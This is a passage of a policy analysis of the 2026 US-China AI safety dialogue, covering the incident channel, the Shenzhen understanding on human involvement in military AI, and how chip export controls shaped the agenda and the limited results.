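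Chinese negotiators apparently knew that these questions were still open. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, cites people involved in the talks as saying that time had been short in September and that the two countries would discuss specifics in November. It suggests that the countries first agree on what counts as a major risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one.

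The September agreement did not cover chips. China's list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes one item on the dialogue and the incident channel, one on tariffs and trade, and one on two giant pandas, but none on chips or export controls.

### Shenzhen and human control of military AI

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the two countries as still setting up the dialogue, according to Shi and Liu (2026) in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*.

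Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The scope is unclear from his remarks, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

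Either version goes further than the 2024 declaration, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. "Involved" describes both an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds and one who examines the evidence for each target. Neither government has a known way to check what the other's weapons do.

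The leaders seem to have agreed on little else about AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a weak source, reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't explain what they are. On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

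It is also unclear whether the promised November session of the AI dialogue took place. Caixin still described the session as due that month when it published a commentary by Gilad Abiri on 24 November, five days after the leaders met. Abiri argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. No report of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December.

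The table compares what the two sides announced about AI at each stage with what is known about chips.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to hold government talks | Trump said the H200 came up; neither side included chips in the plan for AI talks |
| New York, September | First talks, held alongside trade | No reported agreement |
| Washington, September | AI dialogue and incident channel | Absent from China's list of outcomes |
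| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military action, according to Bessent | US controls tightened the same week |

### Whether the American lead made talks possible

Bessent made the best-known argument that American strength led to the talks. He told CNBC that the two sides could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead", and doubted they would be having them if China were "this far ahead of us". He also said the lead was why Beijing was interested in guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

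This is an argument about export controls only if the controls helped create the American lead in AI. Bessent did not say in the interview that they had. He credited the strength of American AI companies, and Trump told Fox News that the United States was ahead because he had let those companies build their own power plants. Analysts such as McGuire reasonably infer that the controls contributed, because they see them as protecting America's advantage in compute.

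The American lead cannot explain why talks resumed in May 2026, because the United States was also ahead in 2024, when it held talks, and in 2025, when it showed little interest in them. Mythos explains the timing better, though it may have mattered to Beijing partly because it was such a striking example of that lead.

Being ahead also gives Washington a reason to refuse limits, because the leading country gives up more if both agree to slow down. Trump told Baier that guardrails do not fit well with competition, and in September he said he was reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent may be right that the lead made it easier to start talking, but it probably also made a serious agreement less likely.

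Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that the harder each country tries to protect itself by getting ahead, the less secure both may become, unless they also adopt shared guardrails. This is consistent with Bessent's account of why the talks began, but if she is right, export controls meant to preserve the lead may also add to the dangers the talks are about.

### Whether controls narrowed the agenda

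The evidence that export controls affected the agenda is stronger. China had raised chips at Geneva in 2024 and had not changed its position, yet chips were missing from every public description of the new dialogue and, by Greer's account, from the main meeting in May. The new US-China Board of Trade could not easily take them up either, because the White House limited it to "non-sensitive goods", which would hardly include chips that need a national security licence.

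China continued to complain about American restrictions elsewhere. In a video call between He and Greer in early November, it expressed concern about US economic and trade measures, according to Xinhua (cited in Sedensky, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*). This suggests that Beijing had accepted separating AI safety from trade disputes without dropping its objections.

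Nobody has said which government asked for this separation. Washington had the clearer interest in it, because it did not want to bargain over national security rules. But Beijing was in a weak position to demand better chips in May, since it was holding up purchases of a chip the United States had already licensed.

In practice the separation was less strict. Curi and Caputo reported that the September meetings in New York would cover AI, trade and rare earths with a flexible agenda, and the same officials handled all three. He Lifeng could have raised chips at any point in the day. Bessent led the AI talks for the United States, and his department also helped write the November rule on renting out American chips.

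A simpler explanation for the focus on non-state actors is that neither government wants terrorists to have a model that can attack power stations. That makes it an easy subject for rivals to discuss, with or without export controls. The controls probably explain why chips were left out, but not why the two sides chose this subject.

### Whether the H200 was an inducement

Some of the timing makes the H200 licences look like a reward for agreeing to AI talks. News that Chinese buyers had been cleared came out on 14 May, the same day Bessent announced the AI protocol. When CNBC asked him about the licences, he said only that there had been "a lot of back-and-forth".

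However, Trump decided to allow the sales four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the United States would have given away its inducement before it had anything to ask for. The sales would also have been a poor inducement if Beijing did not want its companies to buy the chips. No official on either side is known to have described the licences as part of an exchange.

Later events also count against a bargain. Washington gave no known concession on chips when the two sides created the incident channel in September. In November it tightened the controls, and the new BIS rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, because Trump had taken a "very firm line". If China had agreed to talk in return for chips, it would then have had good reason to quit the talks. By Bessent's account,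 it instead agreed to human control of military AI.

Selling the H200 might have improved the general mood before the summit. That is much weaker than an inducement, and many other gestures could have had the same effect.

### Whether Chinese objections limited the result

The Geneva meeting is the main evidence that resentment of export controls can hold back safety talks. Chinese officials spent part of it objecting to the controls, and it ended without a concrete result. If this happened again, the two governments might argue about Nvidia's chips instead of deciding how to report a model that has escaped human control.

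But the Geneva talks are weaker evidence for this view than they first seem. Xi agreed to the declaration on nuclear weapons in November 2024 even though Washington had restricted chip sales in 2022 and again in 2023. In both that case and the Shenzhen understanding, Beijing objected to the controls but still agreed to a modest statement, perhaps because it thought the statement was in its own interest.

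The reports from 2026 also suggest that Washington was at least as responsible for the thin results. In September Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and the two leaders took similar positions in November. China also opposed some limits. Its foreign ministry accused American AI companies of "fear-mongering" when they called for slower development, which the Trump administration had also rejected. Neither government wanted to slow down, which would have ruled out the most demanding agreements even without export controls.

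Resentment may still affect the details. To exchange methods for testing models, each side must reveal something about what its models can do, and Chinese officials have reason to fear that Washington would use this information to design new controls. Americans may worry that they would be teaching Chinese developers how to improve their models. Such fears would make participants reluctant to share information in the meetings, but neither government has published enough about the meetings to show whether this is happening.

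Beijing also sees the talks as part of its broader relationship with Washington. On 28 September Guo said the two countries should hold them to help build a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua. That gives China a reason to keep talking even when it dislikes American chip policy. It also means a quarrel over Taiwan or trade could interrupt the talks, even if the two sides agreed about AI.

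### Whether safety talks should be linked to controls

Most American analysts in this debate want export controls kept out of the talks. They disagree mainly about what the talks should try to achieve.

McGuire wants the United States to tighten its export controls while negotiating with China on AI safety. In the passages that MacCarthy and Schonander quote, he argues that stricter controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety" and that the talks should "not cover export controls". He hopes for agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

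MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep export controls out of the talks, but they think negotiating limits is too ambitious. They propose regular meetings at which technical experts share ways to test models and reduce particular risks, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and failures in critical infrastructure. Neither side would have to make concessions, and each would take the precautions it considered sensible, whatever the other did. They call this approach "parallel", a term borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

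Suppose American researchers develop a good test of whether a model can break into the software that runs a power grid. Under MacCarthy and Schonander's plan, they would explain it to Chinese experts, who could decide whether to use it. Under the kind of agreement McGuire hopes for, both governments might promise to block the release of any model that failed. This would do more to prevent an attack, but each government would need a way to verify that the other was keeping its promise.

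China would also find a safety agreement harder to accept while the export controls were in place. Washington openly uses the controls to hold back Chinese AI, so Beijing could easily see an agreement that constrained Chinese models as another way of doing the same thing. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure to restrict open-weight models, which Chinese companies rely on to spread their technology, as an attack on its competitiveness. They also reject the idea that the United States should offer China better chips in return for limits on those models.

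If the purpose is still to keep powerful models from non-state actors, this caution is a limitation, because open-weight models are a large part of the problem and sharing good practice does not stop a company from publishing one. MacCarthy and Schonander would have the experts work on making such models safer, but they acknowledge that nobody has solved this technically. In November, Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and he presented the American lead as the best defence against them. In May, he had described that lead as the reason the two countries could work together on the problem.

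Chinese scholars writing around the May summit also preferred a limited agenda. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommended technical exchanges, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. She warned that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, which is the danger the September channel could reduce. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the nuclear declaration to other nuclear powers and add detailed rules for carrying it out. He thought that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic and that the two countries would therefore have to agree on "red lines".

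Cai supported cooperation on similar risks but said that exchanges should be reciprocal and that China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned against using AI security as a general excuse to restrict civilian technology, including open-source models and cloud services. Six months later, BIS restricted Chinese companies' access to cloud services from data centres with American chips.

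In the summaries by AI Safety China, none of the three makes an end to chip controls a condition for talks. Their views do not represent official policy, but they suggest that Beijing could accept keeping chip controls separate from the talks, as American analysts recommend. Given her conditions, Cai could accept talks that ignore chip controls, but she would probably reject them if Washington cited shared safety concerns to justify new controls.

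Events in November offer some support for McGuire's view that tighter controls and safety talks can go together. Within days of announcing the new BIS rule, Washington announced an understanding with Beijing on military AI. But the understanding did not require either government to give up a model, a weapon or a sale. China has not yet had to decide whether to accept a significant limit on its AI from a country that is also restricting its access to chips.
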